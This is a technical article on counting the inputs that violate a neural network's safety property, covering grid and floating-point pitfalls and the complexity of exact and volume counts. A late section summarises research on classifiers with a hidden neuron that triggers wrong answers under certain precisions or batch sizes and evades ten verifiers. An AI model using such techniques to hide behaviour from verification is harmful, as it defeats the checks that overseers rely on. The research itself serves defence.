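The small example by Marzari and colleagues uses a strict inequality, so only outputs below 0 are violations. Its last layer is a weighted sum of two ReLU outputs. Unless that layer also adds a constant, the output is exactly 0 wherever both units are off, and a non-strict inequality would count all those inputs as violations. The published count of 8,951 points is correct only for the strict version. The published 87.7% has limited precision as an estimate of the volume share. Its step of 0.01 gave an error of half a percentage point for the example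 network with the non-strict inequality, and a similar error is plausible here if the boundary has a similar length.

### Violations that a grid misses or exaggerates

A grid can miss a violating set completely. Take a variant of the example network that computes

$$y = 0.03 - |x_1 + x_2 - 0.45|,$$

where two ReLU units supply the absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The output is at least 0 when x₁ + x₂ is between 0.42 and 0.48. This is a diagonal strip with an area of 2.7%. On a grid with step 0.1, x₁ + x₂ is always a multiple of 0.1, so no grid point falls in the strip and the count is 0.

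A violating set can miss every grid point only if it is thin. Every input in the region lies within √n·δ/2 of some grid point, so a violating set that contains a ball of this radius also contains a grid point. At step 0.1 the radius is 0.07 for two inputs and 0.11 for five. The largest ball that fits in the strip has a radius of only 0.02. For polytopes whose sides are random, Vempala and a co-author found that the radius of the largest ball inside the polytope is closely related to whether it contains any whole-number point.

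The opposite error occurs when a violating set has no volume but passes through many grid points. If a network computes y = −|x₁ − x₂| and y ≥ 0 is a violation, the violating set is the line x₁ = x₂, which has zero volume. A grid with k steps a side has (k + 1)² points, and k + 1 of them lie on the line, a share of 1/(k + 1). The position of such a line can affect the count more than its length does. Ge (2024), in *Approximate Integer Solution Counts over Linear Arithmetic Constraints*, points out that the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.99 contains no whole-number points, while x₁ + x₂ = 1 contains infinitely many.

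Ge's algorithm repeatedly cuts a set of grid points roughly in half with a plane. Sometimes no position of the plane works, because a tiny shift moves a whole row of points from one side to the other. The algorithm then tilts the plane slightly at random, and one attempt is usually enough.

The next table compares the triangle, the strip and the line on several grids, with y ≥ 0 as the violation. In the shifted grid, x₁ takes the ten values 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, and x₂ takes the ten values 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9.

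| Violating set | Step 0.1 | Step 0.01 | Step 0.001 | Step 0.1, x₁ shifted | Volume share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 | 17.4% | 13.0% | 12.55% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Strip, 0.42 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.48 | 0% | 3.2% | 2.75% | 5% | 2.7% |
| Line, x₁ = x₂ | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

As the grid gets finer, the triangle's share settles steadily, the strip's share jumps from zero to above its true value, and the line's share falls about tenfold with each refinement. The line's share also drops to zero when the grid shifts.

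### Refine, shift and compare

These patterns suggest a procedure for anyone who wants a grid share to stand for a volume share:

1. Compute the share with both the strict and the non-strict inequality. The difference is the share of points that lie exactly on the threshold.
2. Refine the grid at least twice. Choose numbers of steps that aren't multiples of one another, such as 10, 23 and 47, because a grid with 20 steps a side contains every point of the grid with 10.
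3. Shift each grid several times by a random fraction of a step, with a separate fraction for each input.
4. Compare the results, and report the share on the finest grid together with the range across the shifts.

The shifts in step 3 also remove the systematic part of the error. The grid divides the region into cells of side δ and places one point at the same position in every cell. If that position is uniformly random, the probability that a cell's point violates the property equals the violating share of that cell. The average grid share over all shifts is therefore exactly the volume share. For the triangle with ten cells a side, half of the possible shifts give 15% and the other half give 10%, so the average is 12.5%.

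Each input must be shifted independently. Moving both inputs of the strip network by half a step raises x₁ + x₂ by a whole step, so the shifted grid misses the strip again. In three or more dimensions, a single shift can change a count greatly. *A Blichfeldt-type inequality for the surface area* (2007) describes simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, whose only grid points are their corners. Such simplices can contain arbitrarily many grid points after a suitable shift.

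The growth of the count is useful alongside the share when comparing the results. If the violating set has volume and the network has n inputs, a step ten times finer multiplies the count by about 10ⁿ. For the triangle, the count rises from 21 to 1,326 to 125,751, and the factor approaches 100. For the line, it rises from 11 to 101 to 1,001, a factor of about ten each time. Growth by a factor of about 10ⁿ⁻¹ suggests that the violations lie on a surface without volume.

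If the shares from different steps and shifts differ by no more than the boundary error would explain, the share from the finest grid is a reasonable estimate. If some grids contain violations and others contain none, the violating set is thin compared with the step, and the grid has to be finer. Even if no grid contains a violation, a thinner violating strip may exist. A complete verifier can determine whether one does, and if it returns SAT after a count of zero, the grid missed a violation.

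### Turning a grid into a proof

A grid without violations can itself prove that the whole region is safe if the output can't change too quickly between the grid points. A Lipschitz constant L is a cap on that change. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs differ by at most L·d. Since no input is further than √n·δ/2 from a grid point, no input in the region violates y < 0 if every grid point satisfies

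$$y < -\frac{L\sqrt n\,\delta}{2}.$$

The condition is stricter than having no violations on the grid, because each grid point needs a margin. The example network's output changes fastest along the diagonal, where L = √2, so with two inputs the required margin equals the step δ. In the part of the square where both inputs are between 0.3 and 1, the highest output is −0.1, at (0.3, 0.3). A grid with step 0.1 has 64 points there and no violations, but the proof fails because the output at (0.3, 0.3) would have to be below −0.1. With step 0.05, the grid has 225 points, the output only has to be below −0.05 at each, and the proof succeeds.

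The strip network also has L = √2. Its highest output on the grid with step 0.1 is −0.02, which is above the required maximum of −0.1, so the test correctly fails to certify the region. The margin test can't miss a strip if L is correct.

With a point at the centre of each cell, the same reasoning gives guaranteed bounds on a volume share. If the network's output there is above 0 by at least the margin, the whole cell violates the property. If it is below 0 by at least the margin, the cell contains no violating volume. For the example network, with ten cells a side, 10 of the 100 cells certainly violate the property and 5 remain undecided, so the volume share is between 10% and 15%. With 100 cells a side, it is between 12.25% and 12.75%.

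Finding a good L is the difficult part. The simplest method is to find the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a distance, then multiply these factors. The product is a valid upper bound because ReLU never increases the distance between two points, but it is often far above the true constant. If it is ten times too high, the step must be ten times smaller, and a grid over five inputs needs about 100,000 times as many points.

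In 2017 Xiaowei Huang and colleagues developed a verifier for image classifiers that exhaustively searches a discretised region, layer by layer. Min Wu and colleagues later used a Lipschitz assumption to bound the error that discretisation introduces in the search for the largest safe neighbourhood of an image.

### The published rounding experiment

Marzari and colleagues tested the effect of the step on the ACAS Xu property φ₂. They used CountingProVe, their randomised counter, which returns lower and upper bounds that hold with a chosen probability, here at least 99%. They rounded to one, three and five decimals and recorded the average distance between the two bounds. The last column of the table, which is not in their paper, extends the earlier recalculation of the φ₂ grid to the other two steps.

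| Decimals | Width of the interval | Time | Grid points in the φ₂ region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8 percentage points | about 213 minutes | 121 |
| 3 | 2.83 percentage points | about 242 minutes | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 2.2 percentage points | about 315 minutes | 2 × 10²¹ |

One decimal is too coarse, as the number of grid points suggests. The φ₂ region is narrower than 0.1 in three of the five inputs, so a grid in tenths has only one value for each of them. All 121 points then have the maximum distance, the maximum own speed and an intruder speed of 0. Only the two angles vary, so the grid covers a two-dimensional slice of a five-dimensional region. If the tool rounded this way, its one-decimal result could provide very little information about the whole region.

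Marzari and colleagues conclude that coarser rounding is faster but less accurate. Their experiment supports the claim about speed better than the claim about accuracy, because an interval's width does not measure its error. A narrow interval can still miss the true volume share, since its guarantee covers the violating share of whatever grid the tool uses. Measuring the error would require knowing the true rate, and the exact counter timed out on every φ₂ network they list.

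Other results in the paper suggest that the counter itself produces much of the width. Property φ₃, in which the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, holds for all 45 networks, so the true rate is 0%, but the intervals for the five networks listed are 2.26 to 2.88 points wide. On φ₂, the interval for network 3_3 runs from 0% to 2.54%, although the paper also reports a verifier's proof that this network satisfies the property. Intervals can therefore be two to three points wide without any grid error, so the improvement from 2.83 to 2.2 points, which took 30% more time, may have little to do with the grid.

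Marzari and colleagues could have run a better test on one of their two-input networks, which they used to study the counter's other settings. The exact counter had found a violation rate of 55.22% for this network. Repeating the exact count with one, three and five decimals would have shown how much the rate itself changes with the step.

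## Inputs stored as floating-point numbers

The grids so far were evenly spaced. Most networks, however, receive their inputs as float32 numbers, a 32-bit format whose values lie much closer together near 0 than near 1. Marzari and colleagues consider a grid harmless because it can be as fine as the machine allows. Their claim holds for an evenly spaced grid whose step float32 can represent, but fails for a grid made of every float32 number. For the example network, 98.4% of all float32 input pairs violate the property, although the violating triangle covers only 12.5% of the area.

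### How float32 spaces its numbers

A float32 number uses one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction f, which is a whole number from 0 to 2²³ − 1. Its value is

$$x = \pm\left(1 + \frac{f}{2^{23}}\right) \times 2^{E}, \qquad -126 \le E \le 127.$$

For example, 0.3 is 1.2 × 2⁻². The 23 fraction bits can't hold 1.2 exactly, so the format stores 0.3 as about 0.300000012.

Each exponent covers one band of numbers, from 2ᴱ up to 2ᴱ⁺¹, and every band contains 2²³ evenly spaced values. The next band down is half as wide but has the same number of values, so the gap between neighbours halves. Just below 1 the gap is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and at 0.001 it is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The numbers from zero up to 2⁻¹²⁶ form one last group of 2²³ evenly spaced values.

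The bands give the number of values between 0 and 1. The exponents from −1 down to −126 supply 126 bands, and the group next to zero makes 127. Adding the number 1 itself gives

$$127 \times 2^{23} + 1 = 1{,}065{,}353{,}217.$$

Nearly a quarter of all float32 numbers lie in the range from 0 up to but not including 1. *Generating Random Floating-Point Numbers by Dividing Integers* (Goualard, 2020) gives the general formula for the number of values in this range, e × 2ᵖ⁻¹, where e is the format's largest exponent and p is its number of significant bits.

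Only one of the 127 groups lies above 1/2, so about 99.2% of the values are below 1/2. About 92% are below 0.001, and half are below roughly 10⁻¹⁹. If a program scaled ACAS Xu's distance input so that 60,760 feet became 1, half of the possible float32 distances would be shorter than the width of a proton.

### The example network over all float32 inputs

The example network violates its property when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/2. Each input has 127 groups of values, which gives 127² = 16,129 combinations of groups, each containing 2⁴⁶ input pairs. The table sorts these combinations by where the two inputs lie and ignores single points on the boundary.

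| Position of the inputs | Combinations | Violating |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/4 | 125 × 125 = 15,625 | 15,625 |
| One from 1/4 to 1/2, the other below 1/4 | 2 × 125 = 250 | 247 |
| Both from 1/4 to 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| At least one above 1/2 | 253 | 0 |
| Total | 16,129 | 15,872 |

Only the second row needs a calculation. Suppose x₁ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. The pair violates the property if x₁ is at most 1/2 − x₂. The possible x₁ values are evenly spaced, so a share of 1 − 4x₂ of them leads to a violation. In the band from 1/8 to 1/4, x₂ averages 3/16, so a quarter of the pairs violate the property. In the band from 1/16 to 1/8, the violating share is 5/8. The non-violating shares of 3/4, 3/8, 3/16 and so on add up to 1.5, which leaves 123.5 of the 125 combinations. Including the pairs with the two inputs swapped doubles this to 247.

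The share of violating float32 pairs is therefore

$$\frac{15{,}872}{16{,}129} \approx 98.4\%.$$

A finer number format doesn't bring the result closer to 12.5%. With n groups of values between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives a violating share of about 1 − (2n + 3)/n². The 16-bit format float16 has 15 groups and the 64-bit format float64 has 1,023, so their shares are 85.3% and 99.8%. Extra exponent bits add groups near zero, where this network violates its property. Extra fraction bits multiply the number of values in every group equally, so they leave the share almost unchanged.

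The mismatch is larger with more inputs. For the five-input version of the network, at least 85% of all float32 inputs violate the property, because any five values below 1/16 add up to less than 1/2. By volume, 0.026% of the input space violates it.

### Shifting and rescaling the inputs

A count of every float32 input also depends on how the designer encodes the inputs. Suppose a designer changes the encoding and adjusts the first layer's weights and constant so that the network's behaviour stays the same. The violating set still covers 12.5% of the area, but its share of the float32 pairs can change by a factor of more than 30,000:

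| Input that the network receives | Range | Violating share of all float32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 to 1 | 98.4% |
| 256x | 0 to 256 | 98.5% |
| x + 1 | 1 to 2 | 12.5% |
| 2x − 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.0062% |
| 1 − x | 0 to 1 | 0.0031% |

Rescaling alone has little effect on the share, because zero stays in the same corner of the violating triangle. Shifting the inputs moves zero, so after the conversion to 2x − 1, which is common for images, the dense values lie at the centre of the square, while the triangle remains in a corner. Between 1 and 2, float32 has only one band, so its values are evenly spaced and the share agrees with the area.

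Counting all float32 values is still the right method when the question is about the stored values. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) evaluates small networks on every float32 value from −2 to 3 to find each network's largest error. That range contains about 2.15 billion values, 99% of which lie between −1 and 1. This concentration can't distort the maximum, but it would distort an estimate of the fraction of the range that violates a property.

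The yes/no question doesn't need weights either, since one violating float32 input settles it.

### Weighting by gap, fixed-point grids and volume

One remedy is to weight each number by the gap around it. The comments in prng.di.unimi.it's *random real*, a program for drawing random numbers, define the right probability for a floating-point number as the length of the interval of real numbers that round to it. If g(x) is that length, the corrected share for two inputs is

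$$\text{gap-weighted share} = \frac{\sum_{(x_1, x_2)\,\in\,\Gamma} g(x_1)\, g(x_2)}{\sum_{(x_1, x_2)\,\in\,B} g(x_1)\, g(x_2)}.$$

The weights in a band add up to the band's width on the number line. In the example, the combinations with both inputs below 1/4 contribute 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Those with one input between 1/4 and 1/2 contribute another 1/16, for a total of 1/8, the triangle's area. As with an even grid, a small error remains at the boundary, but the gaps near this triangle's edge are at most 6 × 10⁻⁸.

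A fixed-point grid, which has the same step everywhere, is often simpler to use. Between 0 and 1, float32 represents every multiple of 2⁻²⁴ exactly, which gives 16,777,217 values per input. The example network's grid share with this step is 12.500003%. Replacing x with 1 − x maps the grid onto itself, so the share no longer depends on which end of the range is zero. If the inputs run from 1 to 2, the finest such step is 2⁻²³.

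The third remedy is to report the volume share, which remains the better default when float32 is only a container for a continuous measurement.

### What random number generators sample

Many engineers check the share of violating inputs by drawing random inputs and counting violations. Standard generators don't draw all floating-point numbers with equal probability. Most draw a random whole number and divide it by a fixed number. Goualard surveyed the common languages and found that Python, NumPy, Java and Rust all generate a 53-bit whole number and multiply it by 2⁻⁵³. The results lie on an evenly spaced grid that contains less than 0.2% of the float64 numbers between 0 and 1.

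This is close to ideal for estimating a volume share. Testing the example network with NumPy would find about 12.5% violating inputs, which would seem to contradict the 98.4%. Rounding NumPy's draws to float32 comes close to gap weighting, because each float32 number then appears in proportion to the width of the interval that rounds to it.

Random-number generators that work directly in float32 can have small flaws. *Sampling in Floating Point (1/3)* (2022) examines the common method of dividing a 32-bit integer by 2³². This method produces only 83,886,081 distinct values, or 7.87% of those available. Between 1/2 and 1, neighbouring values alternately come up 255 and 257 times instead of 256. The largest integers round to exactly 1, which the generator is supposed to exclude. Using 24 bits instead of 32 avoids the rounding and gives an even grid of about 16.8 million values.

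The same article describes a method, published by Walker in 1974, that can produce nearly all float32 values with the right probabilities. It picks the band from 1/2 to 1 with probability 1/2, the band from 1/4 to 1/2 with probability 1/4, and so on, then picks a value uniformly within the band. This amounts to drawing numbers in proportion to their gap weights.

When a region runs from a to b instead of 0 to 1, programs usually draw u between 0 and 1 and return a + (b − a)u. *Drawing random floating-point numbers from an interval* (2022), a later paper by Goualard, explains that rounding can put the result outside the interval and make the draws neither uniform nor evenly spaced. The paper proposes a replacement, which PHP uses in its getFloat function. The flaws matter most for narrow regions. For example, an interval of width 0.000002 just below 1 contains only about 34 float32 values.

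### Rounding inside the network

The processor also rounds the result of each addition or multiplication in the network to the nearest number in the format, so the order of operations can change the result. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In float64, the same calculation gives 1.

The real-valued model is the network as a mathematical function, without this rounding, and the deployed network is the program that runs on a particular machine. An input near the boundary of the violating set can violate the property in one and not the other, as happens on the example network's grid with step 0.1. In exact decimal arithmetic, 21 of the grid's 121 points violate the property, and six of those lie exactly on the boundary. A computer stores most of these points slightly inaccurately and can compute 1 − x₁ − x₂ in more than one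 order. The next table gives the resulting grid counts.

| Format | Exact arithmetic on the stored inputs | Rounded, adding x₁ and x₂ first | Rounded, computing 1 − x₁ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| float64 | 19 | 21 | 20 |

The float32 values stored for 0.3 and 0.2 add up to slightly more than 1/2, so the real-valued model classifies the input (0.3, 0.2) as safe. The float32 computation rounds the sum to 1/2 and classifies the input as a violation. The float32 count of 20 omits (0.1, 0.4), and the float64 count of 20 omits (0.3, 0.2).

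Rounding hardly matters for the area. When the network runs in float32 and adds x₁ and x₂ first, its output near the boundary is off by less than 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the inputs whose classification could change cover less than 0.000006% of the square. Rounding matters much more for round decimal grids, because they put many points exactly on round thresholds.

In principle, the disagreement can be unlimited. Hwang, Lee and colleagues prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) that for any target function, there is a floating-point network that reproduces the rounded function exactly on inputs between −1 and 1. This holds even for networks without ReLU or any other nonlinear step. Over real numbers, such a network can only compute a weighted sum plus a constant, so one flat surface separates its violating inputs from the rest, but its rounded version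 can have a violating set of any shape. The theorem concerns specially constructed weights and doesn't show that trained networks behave this way.

### Verified networks that fail when they run

A complete verifier's UNSAT answer usually applies to the real-valued model, and the verifier may itself compute with rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They then looked for images that the verifier MIPVerify only just certified as safe from misclassification within a small radius.

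To find such an image, they darkened a test image until a tiny further change would have made the verifier reject it. They then used the verifier to find the point in the neighbourhood where the classifier was closest to an error. Starting from that point, they repeatedly changed pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 and ran the actual network on each result. An attack succeeded if the network misclassified an image after the verifier had ruled out that error.

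They repeated this for 32 images from each collection and for five ways of computing the network's convolution layers in the software library PyTorch:

| Computation of the convolution layers | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
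| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the successes. Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could certify, so these figures don't estimate how often certified networks fail on ordinary inputs. They do show that an UNSAT answer doesn't guarantee how the running program behaves. Marzari and colleagues' exact counter treats a box as entirely safe when its verifier returns UNSAT, so it could miss such violations.

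Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary provides no guarantee. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier isn't enough either, because the proof would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered this. They suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding the output removes any accumulated error.

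Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. They built networks that also exploit the order of operations. In each, they hid a neuron that computes a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and switches the network to wrong answers when the result matches a particular environment. One network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics card, scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% with ten together, because the batch size changed the order of additions.

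Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations, covering eight tools, on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the network that reacts to precision. They also missed the hardest of the three networks that react to the order of additions, although that network's hidden behaviour never appeared in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. All ten detected the easiest of the three.

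For such a network, a count based on the real-valued model could be near zero while the deployed network fails on almost every input. Someone has to plant the hidden neuron, so the risk mainly concerns networks from untrusted sources. Without such a neuron, rounding mostly affects inputs close to the boundary.

### Verifying the code itself

Software verifiers, which analyse program code bit by bit, can account for the rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs with known correct answers. The programs ranged from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the tools on average answered 11% of cases correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest.

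On average, the tools solved 42% of the single-layer programs but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 violations that don't exist. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, solved 162 programs with no wrong answers. Its 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong answers, and its 2026 version solved 114 with none wrong. Bit-exact verification also appears to be a harder problem in theory.

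The same study gives a rough idea of how often rounding changes a result on networks not built to mislead a verifier. Manino and colleagues translated properties from the VNN-COMP competition into C and reran the counterexamples that real-valued verifiers had found. They reproduced a violation for 206 of the 208 properties that had a counterexample. They could not check the properties declared safe in the same way, so they may have missed disagreements there.

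### Tolerances in VNN-COMP 2026

The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 had to decide when a reported counterexample counts as real. Ladner and colleagues describe how they recomputed the output for each submitted input on a processor with fixed software versions, including ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, and ignored any output the tool had supplied. They put counterexamples that passed only because of the 0.0001 tolerance in a separate class, "correct with tolerance".

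The reference output is also rounded. Standardizing the software makes the result reproducible for the competition, but a counterexample very close to the boundary could still fail to count as one on another system.

A count can use the same three-way split into violating, borderline and safe inputs. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the example network's violating area would grow from 12.5% to 12.505%, and a report could give both figures. The effect is larger when the violating set is small. For the version with the constant 0.99, the same tolerance would enlarge the violating set by 2%.

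### Checks on the target implementation

Anyone who publishes a count should run the counted points on the system that will use the network, with the same library version, precision, hardware and batch size, since each of these can change the rounding. If a method returns boxes instead of points, running random samples from both the violating and the safe boxes can reveal disagreements, but it can't rule out rare ones.

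The next check measures how much of the region lies within rounding error of the boundary. It first requires a number E larger than any difference between the outputs of the deployed network and the real-valued model. Running both float32 and float64 versions on many inputs gives an estimate of E, but doesn't guarantee that E exceeds every difference.

By standard error analysis, the rounding error in a float32 sum of n products is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of additions. Each layer's error must then be carried through the weights of the later layers. The bound is often much too large, and it doesn't cover algorithms such as Winograd's. For the hidden neuron's sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the bound is about 6, although an error of 1 is enough to cause the wrong answers. A very large bound is therefore a reason to inspect the weights.

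If a violation means an output of at least 0, the deployed share lies between two shares of the real-valued model on the same inputs:

$$\text{share}(y \ge E) \;\le\; \text{deployed share} \;\le\; \text{share}(y \ge -E).$$

For the example network and E = 10⁻⁷, the two volume shares both round to 12.5% and differ by 0.00001 percentage points. On the grid with step 0.1, the limits are 15 and 21 of 121 points, or 12.4% and 17.4%. They differ because six points lie exactly on the boundary. With 11 steps per side instead of ten, no point lies on the boundary, and both limits are 21 of 144 points, or 14.6%. If the limits remain far apart on grids with no points on the boundary, rounding could affect a substantial part of the region, and the published figure should be the range between them.

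## How hard each form is in theory

The size of the example network's violating set was easy to find only because the set is a triangle. For larger networks, complexity theory describes how computing time grows with the length of the problem's description, which specifies the network, the property and, for a count, the grid step. Theorists consider a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

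Visiting every grid point is not a polynomial-time method, because the number of points can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description. With five inputs, changing the step from 0.1 to 0.001 adds two digits to the description but raises the number of grid points from 161,051 to about 10¹⁵.

### Problems that ask how many

The class NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". An assignment that makes every clause true is the proof. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most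 researchers believe no such method exists.

The class #P contains the matching counting problems. Chistikov and colleagues define it through a relation R between questions x and solutions y. Solutions may be at most polynomially longer than the question, and a computer must be able to check them in polynomial time. A function f belongs to #P if some relation of this kind satisfies

$$f(x) = |\{\, y \mid R(x, y) \,\}|.$$

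Counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula (#3SAT) is #P-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would make every counting problem in #P solvable in polynomial time. The same would be true of every problem in NP, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its count is above zero.

Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. It is easy to find a point in a union of boxes, but Chistikov and colleagues point out that computing the union's volume is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. The difficulty comes from overlaps between boxes in many dimensions. Marzari and colleagues' exact counter avoids this difficulty by splitting the region into boxes that don't overlap, so their volumes can be added.

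### The proof for grids

A proof of #P-completeness must show that the problem belongs to #P and translate a known #P-complete problem into it. For the grid count, Marzari and colleagues spell out only the translation, but membership is easy to show. The solution y is a violating grid point. With five inputs and a step of 0.001, each coordinate fits in ten bits, so a point takes 50 bits. A computer checks the point by running the network once in exact arithmetic and comparing the output with the property.

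The translation comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks and tested it on ACAS Xu. They build a network out of small parts, or gadgets, that imitate logical operations on inputs of 0 and 1. For a clause with the three entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the gadget computes

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result is 0 if all three entries are 0 and 1 otherwise. Without the ReLU unit, a clause with two true entries would give 2. A second gadget turns x into 1 − x for a negated variable. The last layer adds the clause values, so the output for a formula with m clauses is m if every clause is true and smaller otherwise. An output of m counts as a violation.

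The example network contains a two-entry version of this gadget. When x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is 1 minus the value of the clause "x₁ or x₂". The clause is false only at (0, 0), which is why only one of the four binary pairs violated the network's property earlier.

In the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c)", the first clause rules out a = b = c = 0, and the second rules out a = 1 with b = c = 0. The network therefore outputs 2 for six of the eight assignments and 1 for the other two. Every satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, so the grid count equals the number of satisfying assignments. Marzari and colleagues need this one-to-one match because, as they note, the counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't automatically #P-complete.

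The hardness result is for a grid with only the values 0 and 1 on each axis, but it carries over to any fixed step. If the step is 0.001, the region can run from 0 to 0.001 in every input, so each axis has two grid values. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 1,000 then gives the same outputs as the original network gave on the 0/1 grid.

### The same proof on continuous inputs

Marzari and colleagues assume binary inputs "for simplicity" and write that an ε discretisation can relax the assumption. They also state that every input with the output m must consist of zeros and ones, which is true if only binary inputs are allowed but false on the continuous region. The clause gadget outputs 1 at (0.5, 0.5, 0), because the entries add up to 1. For the single clause "a or b or c", seven of the eight assignments (87.5%) are satisfying. Over the continuous cube, the violating set is a + b +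 c ≥ 1, which has a volume of 5/6 (83.3%).

For other formulas there is no match at all. When every input is 1/2, every negation is also 1/2, so the entries of every clause add up to 1.5 and every clause gadget outputs 1. The network therefore has a violating input for every formula, including those that no assignment satisfies.

Katz and colleagues knew that they had to keep the inputs away from such middle values. For a small number ε, they added a gadget for each input that computes

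$$\max(0,\, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\, x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1. It actually holds for every x from 0 to 1. Near the ends of the range the result lies between 0 and ε, and in the middle both terms are zero, which the requirement permits. The input with 1/2 everywhere passes the test, so the proof as printed still turns every formula into a network with a violating input.

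Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified flaws in this discretisation. They report that a later version of the Reluplex paper repairs it, and they give a different repair. Requiring an output of exactly ε works, because the gadget produces that output only at x = 0 and x = 1. This also restores the one-to-one match with satisfying assignments. The yes/no problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues claimed.

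Forcing every input to be exactly 0 or 1 does not help with volume, because the violating set then consists of finitely many separate points. Counting those points is #P-hard even over the real numbers, but the set's volume is zero for every formula. Allowing a small tolerance would leave a tiny cube around each satisfying corner, but together those cubes would fill a negligible part of the region.

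### What counts as a proof over the real numbers

Sälzer and Lange found another gap in the Reluplex paper, in its argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used a violating input as the short proof of a "yes" answer. This works on a grid, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and the paper did not show that a "yes" answer guarantees a violating input with a short description.

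To close the gap, Sälzer and Lange use the on/off state of every ReLU unit as the proof. Once these states are known, the network is linear, and checking the proof means deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. Linear programming does this in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with a short description, so if any violating input exists, a short one does too.

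The example network has one unit, so there are two cases. If the unit is on, a violating input must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/2, and these inequalities have solutions in the square. If it is off, the output is −1/2 and no input violates the property. Verifying a network with a fixed number of ReLU units requires only a fixed number of linear programs, so it takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has.

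On a grid, the number of short proofs is the grid count. Over the real numbers, where the proofs are on/off patterns, it is the number of activation regions that contain a violating input. For the example network that number is 1, whatever the size of the triangle. Such regions are also hard to count in general. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, collected six definitions of a network's linear regions from the literature and proved that counting the regions is #P-hard under each, even with one hidden layer.

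### Volume is #P-hard too

A different construction makes the network itself turn continuous inputs into bits. Place two extra ReLU units behind each input and combine them into a steep ramp:

$$r(x) = \max\!\left(0,\, s\left(x - \tfrac12\right)\right) - \max\!\left(0,\, s\left(x - \tfrac12\right) - 1\right), \qquad s = n \cdot 2^{\,n+2}.$$

The function r(x) is 0 for x up to 1/2, rises to 1 over an interval of width 1/s, and stays at 1 after that. The clause gadgets then take r(x₁), ..., r(xₙ) as inputs instead of x₁, ..., xₙ.

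Suppose first that each ramp were a perfect switch that jumps from 0 to 1 just above 1/2. Each of the 2ⁿ assignments would then occupy a box of side 1/2, and the volume share would be exactly the share of satisfying assignments. The real ramps can give a different answer only where at least one input lies on its ramp. Each input does so in a fraction 1/s of the region, and all n inputs together account for a fraction of at most n/s. This gives

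$$\left|\, \text{volume share} - \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n} \,\right| \;\le\; \frac{n}{s} \;=\; \frac{1}{2^{\,n+2}}.$$

Multiplying the volume share by 2ⁿ therefore gives the number of satisfying assignments to within 1/4, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the exact count. A fast method for computing exact volumes could be used to count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula, so the volume problem is #P-hard.

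With two inputs, r has slope 32. If the example network receives r(x₁) and r(x₂) instead of x₁ and x₂, its violating area grows from 12.5% to 26.6%. Multiplying the new area by 4 gives 1.06, which rounds to 1, the number of binary pairs that violate the property.

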